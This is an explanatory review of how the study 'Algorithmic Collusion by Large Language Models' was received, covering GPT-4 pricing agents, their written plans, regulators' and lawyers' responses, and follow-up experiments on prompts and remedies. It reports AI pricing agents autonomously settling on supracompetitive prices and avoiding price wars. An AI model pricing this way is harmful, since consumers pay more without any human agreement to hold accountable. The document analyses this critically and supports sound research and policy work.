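# Reception and criticism of "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models"

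## What the study tested and what it found

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested what happens when competing firms let a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, set their prices. They built a simulated market with two sellers, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's price, and told it to maximise long-run profit. Prices settled well above the level that competition would produce, although nobody had told the models to cooperate and they could not talk to each other. The paper was posted in March 2024 and last revised in August 2026. Debate since then has been about how to interpret the result.

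### Price competition between two firms

In the Bertrand model, the standard model of price competition, firms set prices simultaneously and customers then choose what to buy. A firm that lowers its price sells more units but earns less on each. The competitive price, or static Bertrand–Nash price, is the one at which no firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price while its rivals keep theirs unchanged. It can be well above cost if the products differ, since some customers will pay more for the one they prefer. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge to maximise their joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

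Firms can reach high prices by agreeing on them, which makes them a cartel. They can also reach high prices without communicating. If each firm expects a price cut to provoke cuts in return, each may choose not to cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to address under competition law, which mostly targets agreements.

The simulated market fits in one formula. If the two firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

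$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different the two products are: the smaller this number, the faster customers desert the dearer firm. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing, and the 100 sets the scale, so that each round works like a market of a hundred potential buyers. Each unit costs 1 to make, which leaves a profit of $(p_i - 1)$ times the quantity sold.

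With these numbers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. For some example prices, the formula gives the following profits for one round.

| Firm A charges | Firm B charges | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.60 | 1.92 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

In the third row, firm A charges 1.60 and firm B charges 1.92. Firm A's term in the formula is $e^{1.6}$, or about 4.95, and firm B's is $e^{0.32}$, or about 1.38. Firm A therefore sells 100 × 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.38 + 1), or about 68 units, and makes 0.60 on each. Its profit is about 40.5, well above the 33.75 it would have earned by leaving its price at 1.92. Firm B earns less than it would have under plain competition.

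So two firms at the monopoly price can each gain by undercutting the other, but if both keep doing so, prices fall back towards 1.47. Prices might stay high because the firms are tacitly colluding, with each expecting the other to match any cut. If B matches A's cut in the next round, A's gain of about 6.8 turns into a loss of about 6.5 in every round that follows. Alternatively, whoever sets the prices may not have noticed that a cut would raise profit.

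### Q-learning and its sceptics

Both explanations had been proposed before anyone tried language models. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used the same market and demand parameters, but prices were set by an older kind of program that learns by trial and error, a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face (here, the pair of prices from the last round) and a column for every possible price. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. With fifteen possible prices, the table has 3,375 cells. After every round, the program updates one cell by taking a weighted average of the old estimate and a new one, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the new situation. It picks prices at random at first, then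 increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate.

Pairs of these programs ended up with high prices, and their profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues did not count high prices alone as collusion, which in their usage requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes high prices worth keeping. Without one, high prices may be a failure to optimise. So once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, more or less regardless of how deep the forced cut had been. In most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds, and in over 95% of cases the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. The programs also priced close to the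 competitive level when the researchers took away their memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on how each program responded to the other.

Doubts about its practical importance centred on time, because at typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) uses the German petrol market for comparison. Prices there change about once an hour, so a million rounds would take 114 years. Frick's own, more modern learning algorithm can settle in about 50,000 rounds, but that would still take almost six years. Firms could train their programs in a simulator first, but Calvano and colleagues found that little of the coordination carried over to a new partner. When they re-paired trained programs, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then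 recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

It is also unclear why a firm would keep using such a program. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel ran Q-learning against a simple alternative pricing rule and found that Q-learning could perform very poorly. Calvano and colleagues had shown that a clever opponent can gain little by exploiting a fully trained program, but they left open what happens during the long learning phase. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026, the critics add that the simulations commit both firms to the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment, which they think suggests an explicit cartel agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software.

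den Boer and colleagues also attacked the forced-cut test itself. They showed that strategies with nothing collusive about them can generate the same dip and recovery in prices. That objection matters for language models too, because it concerns how anyone can tell collusion from its imitation.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Language models come already trained, so Fish and colleagues could skip the hundreds of thousands of rounds of training. They first tested whether several models could find the profit-maximising price in a market with a single seller, giving each model three runs. Only GPT-4 found it every time. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 never did, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs. The test matters for the argument about mistakes, because a model's high prices against competitors reveal little if it cannot find the best price as the only seller.

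In the main experiment, two GPT-4 pricing agents competed for 300 rounds. The authors ran this 21 times with each of two instruction texts, P1 and P2, giving both agents in a run the same text. P1 repeats the profit goal, while P2 mentions that undercutting a rival sells more. In case the model handled particular numbers oddly, the authors also varied the currency scale and divided it out of the results.

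Every round, each agent received a fresh prompt with the instructions, the cost of a unit, and a ceiling above which no customer would buy. The prompt also listed both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds. It left out the demand formula and the fact that a computer was setting the rival's prices, and it contained no suggestion to retaliate against price cuts.

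GPT-4 keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the authors gave each agent two text files, one for plans and one for insights. In each round, the agent wrote its observations, then new contents for both files, and finally a price. The next round's prompt included what it had written in the files. Each agent's files were private, and the two agents could communicate only through the prices they set. In a separate test with a single seller, agents with both files found the monopoly price in all 12 runs, but in only 6 when the authors wiped the files between rounds.

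Both instruction texts led to prices and profits above the competitive level, averaged over the last 50 of 300 rounds. P1 produced the higher prices, some of them above the monopoly level, and profits close to the maximum the two firms could jointly earn. P2's average price of about 1.69 and average profit of about 28.6 were lower, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

This answers the complaint about training time, at least within the simulation, but it does less to answer the complaint about exploitation. In the main experiment, each agent competed only against a copy of itself with the same instructions, which is the synchronised arrangement that den Boer and colleagues object to. The study also included smaller tests with agents that differed from each other.

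Whether the result counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, to mean prices above the competitive level. They are particularly concerned with autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which learning algorithms reach such prices without any human designing them to. Many economists use a stricter definition. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe the prevailing view as holding that collusion requires threats of punishment, and that an algorithm that reaches high prices without them must be pricing badly. The main experiment shows collusion in this market under the broad definition, but whether it does under the strict one depends on why the agents kept their prices up.

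### Why the prices stayed high

The agents write out their plans, which provides a kind of evidence that Q-learning can't. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and picked out the 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". They sorted these using an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared each sentence with two reference points, one built from phrases such as "Avoid a price war" and the other from phrases such as "Start a price war". Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the first reference point, and about 60% of those 221 came from P1 agents.

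The sorting is probably sound, though it was checked on only 14 sentences. All 14 were sorted correctly, but eight of them had also been used to define the reference points. A bigger concern is that the agents rarely wrote about price wars, which came up in fewer than three of every thousand sentences.

There is also the familiar problem that what a language model writes about its reasons need not be what drives its output. The authors met this one with an experiment they call implantation. Because they could rewind the simulation to any round, they went back to rounds 2 to 13 of every run, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again with the same market history in front of it. One of the sentences advised against cutting the price sharply, since that could set off a price war and eat into profit. Over 3,024 such trials the agents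 set prices 0.039 higher on average than they had in the original runs. The authors put this at about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and cost. (Measured against the gap between 1.92 and 1, it is nearer 4%.)

They also acknowledge that the comparison mixes two changes, because they blanked the insights file as well to stop the old insights from contradicting the new plan. A companion test largely addresses this problem. When they implanted sentences about undercutting instead and blanked the insights in the same way, prices fell by 0.038. An empty file cannot by itself push prices up in one case and down in the other, so the content of the sentence must matter. It remains uncertain how much of each shift was caused by the sentence alone.

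The implanted sentences raised P2 agents' prices by 0.058 and P1 agents' by 0.020. Fish and colleagues take this to suggest that P1 agents were already disposed to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention them. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if P1 agents were already charging more in those early rounds and so had less room to raise prices. Either way, the effect is modest. The average increase is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, which is about 0.45.

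Avoiding a price war makes sense only if the rival would start one, and so the authors looked for retaliation in the prices themselves. They fitted a regression, a statistical estimate of how an agent's price varied with two things, its own price in the round before and its rival's:

$$p_i^t = \text{constant} + \gamma\, p_i^{t-1} + \delta\, p_{\text{rival}}^{t-1} + \text{error}$$

The constant differs for each firm in each run, so the estimate does not simply reflect higher prices in some runs than in others. The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.103 for P1 agents and 0.022 for P2 agents, though the P2 estimate was only weakly distinguishable from zero. The coefficient on an agent's own last price was larger, at 0.484 for P1 and 0.280 for P2, so a price change fades over several rounds. Fish and colleagues interpret the two coefficients together as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments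 that is steeper under P1.

The direction of the response fits that reading, but the response should be too small to deter undercutting. If one agent cuts its price by 0.32, from 1.92 to 1.60, as above, the P1 coefficient in the paper's table implies that the other would lower its own price by 0.103 × 0.32, or about 0.033. For P2 the reduction is about 0.007. Calvano's programs, in contrast, cut their prices by about 0.24 from a settled price of 1.78. Even if the undercutter stayed at 1.60 permanently, the P1 estimates imply that the other agent would lower its price by only about 0.064 in total, to roughly 1.86. The undercutter would then keep earning about 38 a round, more than the 33.75 it gave up.

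The regression averages over ordinary price movements in rounds 101 to 300, but an agent might react quite differently to a sudden deep cut. Fish and colleagues point out that a threat cannot be detected from recorded prices if no agent had to carry it out. They did not force a price cut and observe the response, as Calvano and colleagues had done with Q-learning. Their evidence that agents were reluctant to start a price war is therefore stronger than their evidence about whether a rival would have fought one.

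## How regulators, antitrust commentators and journalists responded

### Competition authorities

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the study as a warning to businesses in its post *AI and collusion* (4 March 2026). It wrote that pricing agents built on language models "may be prone to colluding anonymously", presumably meaning autonomously, and remarked on how sensitive they were to prompts. It cited the study again as evidence that AI agents can converge on supracompetitive prices when they interact repeatedly. But it also described the field as young and without a consensus, and mentioned work by Keppo and colleagues suggesting that the risk is lower when agents are more numerous and varied.

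The CMA describes four ways in which algorithms might lead to collusion. People may agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a case the authority decided in 2016. Rivals may pass information to each other through a shared supplier. A firm's software may respond to rivals so predictably that competition weakens. An advanced system told only to maximise profit may arrive at coordinated prices by itself. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this last possibility.

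Most of the accompanying advice is about contact between firms, such as not sharing sensitive information and taking care when a competitor uses the same algorithm. For language models, the CMA also suggests that businesses consider testing how a pricing tool reacts to changes in prompt wording and writing explicit anti-collusion constraints into its instructions.

The first suggestion follows from the gap between P1 and P2, but it is harder to act on than it sounds. A firm can find out that one prompt leads to higher prices than another, but to know whether either price is supracompetitive, it would need the competitive price. The researchers could calculate that price only because they had written the demand formula.

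The case for anti-collusion constraints is weaker. The main experiment did not include one, and a model might not recognise its own pricing as collusion. In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers. It said that it would not, and described the illegal conduct as setting prices "in collaboration with competitors". A pricing agent could abide by that assurance and still price as the GPT-4 agents did, since they never collaborated with anyone in the ordinary sense. Fish and colleagues use the exchange to make a similar point about merchants, who might ask for such an assurance, receive it, and charge collusive-looking prices in good faith.

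The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich-country governments, was more reserved. Its secretariat prepared a note, *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets*, for a meeting of competition officials in December 2025. The secretariat wrote that generative AI could, "so far hypothetically", stabilise prices in concentrated markets without any agreement. The note does not cite the study, which had been public for about twenty months by then.

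The two positions can be reconciled. The OECD could accept that a simulation can show language models are able to reach high prices, and still regard the effect on real markets as hypothetical. In the August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Adoption makes the question more pressing, but it does not by itself show that the tools have raised prices.

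The European Commission's competition department has at least discussed the paper. The authors thank participants in its cartel seminar series for their comments, which suggests interest but doesn't show what the Commission thinks of the result. They also quote *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department. The quotation doesn't imply that Glad endorses the study, which he does not mention in the body of the speech. He is mainly concerned with a different problem, competitors feeding confidential data into a shared model.

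### Commentators and the press

Jain and Kiran (2025) complain in the *Tech Policy Press* article *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* that discussion of algorithmic collusion has concentrated on data and optimisation. They begin with research on agents cooperating on shared tasks, and reason that the same ability could resemble collusion in a competitive market. The comparison of prompts P1 and P2 in "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" is more direct evidence on their question, because those agents were competing and only the prompt differed. The consultancy Keystone, which has run its own experiments, recommends assessing pricing systems case by case to keep the efficiency gains.

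Press coverage is a poor guide to how the GPT-4 study was received, because prominent stories about colluding algorithms were about other research. Bloomberg and Fortune reported on Q-learning programs, studied by researchers at Wharton and in Hong Kong, that traded financial assets instead of pricing consumer products. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) is mainly about simple pricing algorithms. These stories helped make algorithmic collusion a familiar idea.

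### Whether the law would call it collusion

The main American law against cartels, the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In a 2026 post, the antitrust scholar Herb Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between independent actors. This is why tacit collusion has long been hard to prosecute. He quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote in 1941 that firms that learn from experience will eventually behave as though they had combined.

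European law has a similar limit. As the OECD notes, EU courts look for some communication and sense of mutual commitment, and firms may adapt to what they expect rivals to do so long as they decide independently. The UK's main prohibition covers agreements and "concerted practices", but the CMA can also open a market investigation and may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached any understanding.

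In the United States, the software company RealPage collected private rental data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. In the November 2025 settlement that Glad describes, it agreed to use only rental data at least twelve months old and to accept oversight by a court-appointed monitor. Courts dismissed two recent cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. Lawyers call such an agreement the "rim" of a wheel in which the software supplier is the hub and the competitors are the spokes.

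The simulated firms in the GPT-4 experiment had no rim and, in the relevant sense, no hub. Each agent saw both firms' prices but only its own sales and profits. Glad suggests that a shared model could become a hub if competitors knowingly gave it confidential data, because many AI providers train on what users type by default and the model could then carry information from one firm to another. Both agents ran on the same OpenAI model, but Fish and colleagues explain that the experiment's queries were excluded from training, so information could not pass between the agents this way. Two real firms that behaved like the simulated ones would probably have made no agreement that an American prosecutor could charge.

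This is a good reason not to describe the agents as having broken the law, but it does not change the measured prices, and it is part of what worries the authors. They quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that self-learning algorithms might be very difficult to prosecute because firms may not know what strategy their software has learned. Hovenkamp, by contrast, writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. A reader commenting on his post asked whether the law could reach the high prices that result if firms simply tell their agents to maximise profit and the agents communicate and learn to avoid competing. Hovenkamp's principle suggests that it could not, unless the people behind the agents had agreed to something.

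Some American advocates of stricter enforcement cite the study alongside the Q-learning experiments as a reason to revisit antitrust law's requirement of an agreement. The underlying argument is much older than language models. The judge Richard Posner argued that firms in a concentrated market can make a tacit agreement when one raises its price and the others accept the invitation by matching it. Donald Turner, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, objected that a court would have nothing sensible to forbid, since it can't order firms to ignore each other's prices.

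Language models change Turner's objection a little, because a court could order a firm to change its prompt. The difference between P1 and P2 shows that such an order could affect prices. But the order would be hard to write, because P1 contains nothing more suspicious than advice to protect profitability. One experimental market is also weak evidence for changing a rule that governs every concentrated industry.

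Some firms may still be liable because of what their staff knew. According to the OECD, cases without an agreement are difficult because it is hard to find evidence of intent and foreseeability. Glad says that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, and that "the model did it" is no answer to a prosecutor, though his examples still involve some understanding between competitors. Publicity for the study could still matter, because a firm that has read the CMA's warning will find it harder to claim that it did not foresee high prices.

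### Whether economists should call it collusion

Fish and colleagues' broad definition of algorithmic collusion, supracompetitive outcomes that nobody designed the algorithms to produce, comes from a 2024 paper by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn. They thought it premature to define the term precisely and offered this version as provisional. Meylahn is also one of the critics who argued that Q-learning could produce false signs of punishment, so the definition came partly from someone skeptical of evidence for collusion.

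Researchers can apply the definition by measuring prices, without working out an algorithm's strategy. But it doesn't distinguish clever coordination from bad pricing. In the P1 runs that ended above the monopoly price, a competent cartel would have lowered its prices, because both firms could have earned more, yet the definition still counts these runs as collusion.

The stricter definition avoids this by requiring threats, and treats high prices without them as bad pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, shows that high prices can arise without either threats or bad pricing.

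One study considers a market in which one seller commits to a learning algorithm and a second seller then chooses its prices to do well against it. The first seller's algorithm has no regret, a common benchmark for competent learning, which means that over time it earns on average about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. Prices end up close to the monopoly level even when the second seller uses a fixed pattern of prices, which cannot serve as a threat because it never responds to anything.

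A small version of the effect appears in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Suppose firm B keeps its price at 1.65 while firm A experiments until it finds its own most profitable price.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| B holds at 1.65 and A replies | 1.55 | 1.65 | 30.0 | 23.7 |
| B cuts to 1.50, before A reacts | 1.55 | 1.50 | 23.0 | 25.6 |
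| B stays at 1.50 and A replies | 1.48 | 1.50 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

Both firms earn more in the second row than they would under ordinary competition. B could gain for a while by cutting its price to 1.50, but A would learn to charge about 1.48 and B would finish with 22.7, less than it started with. So B has reason to keep its price up. In the last row, A is responding to the new price in the most profitable way, as any competitor would, rather than punishing B.

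The GPT-4 agents were not necessarily doing this, since they set prices simultaneously and P1 prices were mostly higher than those in the example. But the result means that if a future test found that the agents never punish undercutting, critics could not conclude from that alone that the agents were simply pricing badly.

The example also makes the study's evidence of retaliation harder to interpret. A firm that always chose the best reply to its rival's last price would also follow a price cut, by roughly 0.4 for every 1 the rival cut. The P1 agents' estimated response was weaker, even with delayed effects added. A positive response can't establish punishment without other evidence, because ordinary competition would produce one too.

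Bichler and co-authors, who published their own experiments in October 2026, avoid the term "collusion". Their choice matters little for "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" if its claim is that prices rose above the competitive level without anyone intending it. It matters more for the claim that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war, because that claim is about strategy and needs evidence beyond the prices.

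### How the authors' wording changed

In the first version's abstract, Fish and colleagues wrote that the agents "autonomously collude" and that the findings "underscore the need for antitrust regulation". In the August 2026 abstract, they write that the agents "quickly and autonomously reach supracompetitive prices and profits" and that the findings reveal challenges for "any future regulation".

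The newer description of the agents is easier to defend because a reader can accept it without deciding what counts as collusion. The change on regulation is larger. An experiment can show that a rule about prompts would be hard to write, but whether governments need one also depends on how often firms use these agents, what happens in real markets and what regulation would cost.

The paper still uses "collusion" in its title and body. In the introduction, the authors answer their central question by stating that generative AI algorithms "exhibit autonomous algorithmic collusion", with the broad definition in a footnote. Elsewhere they prefer "collusive-like". They also acknowledge that their simulated market leaves out many real-world complexities.

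## How far the instructions and the setup decide the result

In the GPT-4 experiment, a few lines of instruction made a large difference to prices. Fish and colleagues treat this as a problem for regulators, because if phrases that look harmless can raise or lower prices, reading a firm's prompt may reveal little about how its agent will behave. A sceptic could conclude instead that the high prices are an artefact of the few prompts the researchers happened to write.

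The authors can reply that P1 and P2 set the same goal, that neither would look to a merchant like an invitation to collude, and that both led to supracompetitive prices. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on choosing P1. The sceptic's best point is that the authors wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting ones that firms use, so nobody knows whether P1 is typical. If one rewording can lower prices substantially, another might lower them to the competitive level. When the authors repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, they used only P1, the prompt that had led to higher prices.

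### What differs between P1 and P2

Both prompts call long-run profit the agent's "TOP PRIORITY" and encourage it to explore many pricing strategies. P1 tells it to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead suggests "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". P2 ends by advising the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that no other would earn more.

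P1 led to higher prices and profits than P2, and the difference is clearer for prices (p < 0.00001) than for profits (p < 0.05).

Because the texts differ in several ways at once, the comparison can't show which phrase mattered. The main experiment also had no runs with the shared opening alone, so it is unclear whether P1 raised prices, P2 lowered them, or both. There is some evidence in the agents' plans. When the authors sorted every sentence in the plans into 20 themes, undercutting was the theme most overrepresented under P2, while P1 plans leaned most towards keeping prices in a profitable range. Implanting sentences about undercutting lowered P1 agents' prices by 0.050 and P2 agents' by only 0.025. This is consistent with P2 agents already being inclined to undercut.

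A more specific objection is that only agents given P2 are told that lower prices bring more sales. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that giving Q-learning programs similar information could change their prices considerably, so perhaps P1 agents charged more because they lacked this information. To check, Fish and colleagues asked new agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor typically brings more sales. All 20 answers with each prompt were yes.

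Ignorance on the agents' part is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. A reminder could still matter, because an agent that gives the right answer when asked won't necessarily use it when setting a price, and P2 repeats the point every round. The gap would then come from emphasis, which is close to the authors' interpretation.

### Discounting and auctions

In theory, firms find tacit collusion harder to sustain when they care less about the future, because later punishment weighs less against an immediate gain. The authors therefore wrote a third text, P3, which keeps P2's goal of profit across many rounds but adds that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price over 12 runs barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 under P2.

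Plans written under P3 were also 1.7 times as likely as P2 plans to discuss price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. The authors speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents focus on it. But the extra discussion did not come with higher prices, which is a reason not to read the plans too literally.

P3 is a weak test of the theory because it leaves open how strongly the agent should prefer early profit. An agent that valued next round's profit at 99% of this round's would satisfy the instruction and still have good reason to avoid a price war. Keppo, Li and colleagues gave their agents explicit numbers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Pairs told to ignore future profit charged 1.47, the competitive price, while pairs told to value each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's charged 1.80. They used a different model, so the comparison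 with P3 is loose, but it suggests that instructions can bring prices down to the competitive level when they change the goal unambiguously.

The auction experiment isolates the effect of wording better than the comparison of P1 and P2. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Under full competition, both would bid the item's whole value and earn nothing. The two instruction texts differed in a single clause: one included a reminder that lower bids "will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", and the other a reminder that higher bids "will make you more likely to win the auction".

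Over 12 runs with each text, bidders earned an average of 0.115 of the item's value with the first text and 0.006 with the second. The average winning bid was therefore about 77% of the item's value with the first and 99% with the second.

The auction experiment is the sceptic's best evidence from within the study. According to the abstract, the results "extend to auction settings", but that is true of only one of the two texts, and bidding was almost fully competitive with the other. The experiment also supports the paper's argument, since both clauses are accurate statements about auctions and a regulator would have no obvious reason to object to either. The two readings are compatible because harmless-looking wording can decide whether agents compete, and an experiment with a few texts therefore can't show how often they will.

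### Other prompts and languages

Jain and Kiran ran a small test in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total supply determines prices. Two agents built on Google's Gemini each decided how much to make of two products. When instructed to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics, the agents had partly specialised in different products by round five. With instructions that emphasised efficiency, each had taken over one product by round two. Jain and Kiran interpret this as market division, a form of collusion in which firms split up a market to avoid competing with each other.

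The direction of the result fits P1 and P2, since less combative wording went with less competition in both experiments. But Jain and Kiran describe only ten rounds with each prompt, and they do not compare prices with a competitive benchmark. Specialisation is also not necessarily collusive, since a firm might concentrate on the product its rival makes less of simply because that product sells for more.

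Translating the instructions should matter even less, since a good translation keeps their meaning. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, tested this in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), using a two-firm market where the competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Portuguese, and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in Portuguese. In some runs they added the line "You are encouraged to actively explore your price to obtain more profit". The table gives each firm's median price.

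| Model and language | Plain instructions | With the line about exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.30 and 7.30 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00 | 8.30 and 8.30 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36 | 7.01 and 8.90 |

Every median price was above the competitive price, and Gemini's prices were higher in Portuguese. The extra line raised Gemini's prices in both languages, and in Portuguese they exceeded the monopoly level. P2 encourages exploration more strongly than P1 but led to lower prices, so a phrase may not have the same effect in every prompt.

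These figures come from runs that the authors selected as representative, and they acknowledge that separating the effect of the model from chance would take further analysis. High prices did not always bring high profits. With plain instructions, Gemini's English agents earned about 3,170 and 3,180 a round, slightly less than the 3,200 each would have earned at the competitive price. When the agents could also talk to each other, the median prices of Gemini's Portuguese agents fell to 4.95 and 5.44, below the competitive price, although the paper's discussion describes Portuguese as the more profitable language in that condition. Language may well affect the results, but the study shows little about how much or in which direction.

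### Warnings and penalties

The CMA has suggested writing anti-collusion constraints into prompts, but this helps only if agents follow them. Keppo and colleagues report that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini are sensitive to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Garra (2026) provides more detailed evidence in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which rebuilds the market of Fish and colleagues with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

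Over 21 runs with each text, P1 again led to higher prices than P2. But the average price under P2 was below the competitive level, and only 29% of P2 runs ended above that level. For this model, the sceptic was right that a different wording could make the supracompetitive result disappear.

Garra then tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and that sustained supracompetitive pricing might lead to penalties. The second deducted penalties from the agents' profits without telling them why:

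$$\text{profit the agent sees} = \text{profit earned} - \phi X$$

Here $X$ is a running total of past overcharges, which fades over time, and $\phi$ is the chance of detection, which rises the longer prices stay high. The third remedy added another seller that charged random prices close to the two-firm competitive price. Each condition had seven runs with each text.

| Condition | P1 price | P2 price | P1 runs above competitive price | P2 runs above competitive price |
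|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 | 2 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 | 4 |
| Penalties | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 | 2 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 | 0 |

The competitive price is about 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.39 in the last, because a third seller increases competition.

The warning removed more than half of P1's markup over the competitive price, but most runs still ended above that price. Replacing P1 with P2, which did not mention competition law, lowered prices by 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the warning. The larger drop does not make P2 a good remedy, because P2 may have pushed the agents to chase sales. Two firms charging 1.398 would earn about 19 each, less than the 22.3 they would earn at the competitive price. Prices under P2 were slightly higher with the warning, though with seven runs that could be chance.

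Garra also reports that the warning reduced the number of sentences about price wars from 1,610 to 503. The first count appears to cover 42 runs and the second only 14, which would leave the number per run almost unchanged.

The warning is limited because the agents had no sure way to tell whether their own prices were supracompetitive. Penalties avoid this problem because they show up in profits, although a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price to set them. The third seller had the largest effect, but recruiting one is a much bigger intervention than editing a prompt. Garra describes the estimates as exploratory because they come from few runs and a single model.

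### What the agent sees

A firm that uses a pricing agent must also decide what data the model sees, what it remembers, how often it acts and in what form it answers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, showed that these choices can matter as much as the wording of the instructions.

Competition is harsher in their main market than in the one Fish and colleagues used, because the two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, and customers will pay at most 0.36. The firms choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart, and the competitive range is 0.10 to 0.126.

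Bichler and colleagues modelled one type of agent on the original study. It set a price every round after seeing up to 100 past rounds in full, including the rival's prices. The other type acted only once every 25 or 50 rounds, after seeing a summary of how each of its own prices had performed but not the rival's prices. It gave a probability for each of the 21 possible prices, and the software used these probabilities to draw a price every round.

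When the agents with full histories played copies of themselves, they kept prices high and left consumers 15% of the total gains from trade. The agents with summaries gradually lowered their prices to the competitive range and left consumers 95%. All the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the prompt for the 50-round version had the same profit-oriented framing as the prompt for the agents with full histories.

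Summaries can drive prices down. Suppose two firms both charge 0.295 and share 1,000 customers, so that each earns about 98. If one of them draws 0.282, it wins every customer and earns 182, while the other earns nothing. That firm's summary now shows a higher profit at the lower price, and its rival's shows no profit at 0.295. Both agents have reason to put more weight on lower prices, and the process can repeat until little profit remains.

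An agent that sees the rival's prices round by round can notice that the rival follows its price cuts, and may decide that undercutting isn't worth it. The agents' written plans fit this explanation. When agents had full histories and could see the rival's prices, they discussed the rival's behaviour in at least 96% of their plans. When they had summaries instead and couldn't see the rival's prices, they did so in at most 6%. Similarly, Calvano and colleagues had earlier found that their Q-learning programs priced close to the competitive level once they could no longer remember past prices.

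Bichler and colleagues tested which features of the original study mattered by changing them separately and in combination in the same market, with five runs of each version. Asking for probabilities instead of one price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each lowered prices roughly halfway from the monopoly level to the competitive level. With all the changes together, prices ended 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

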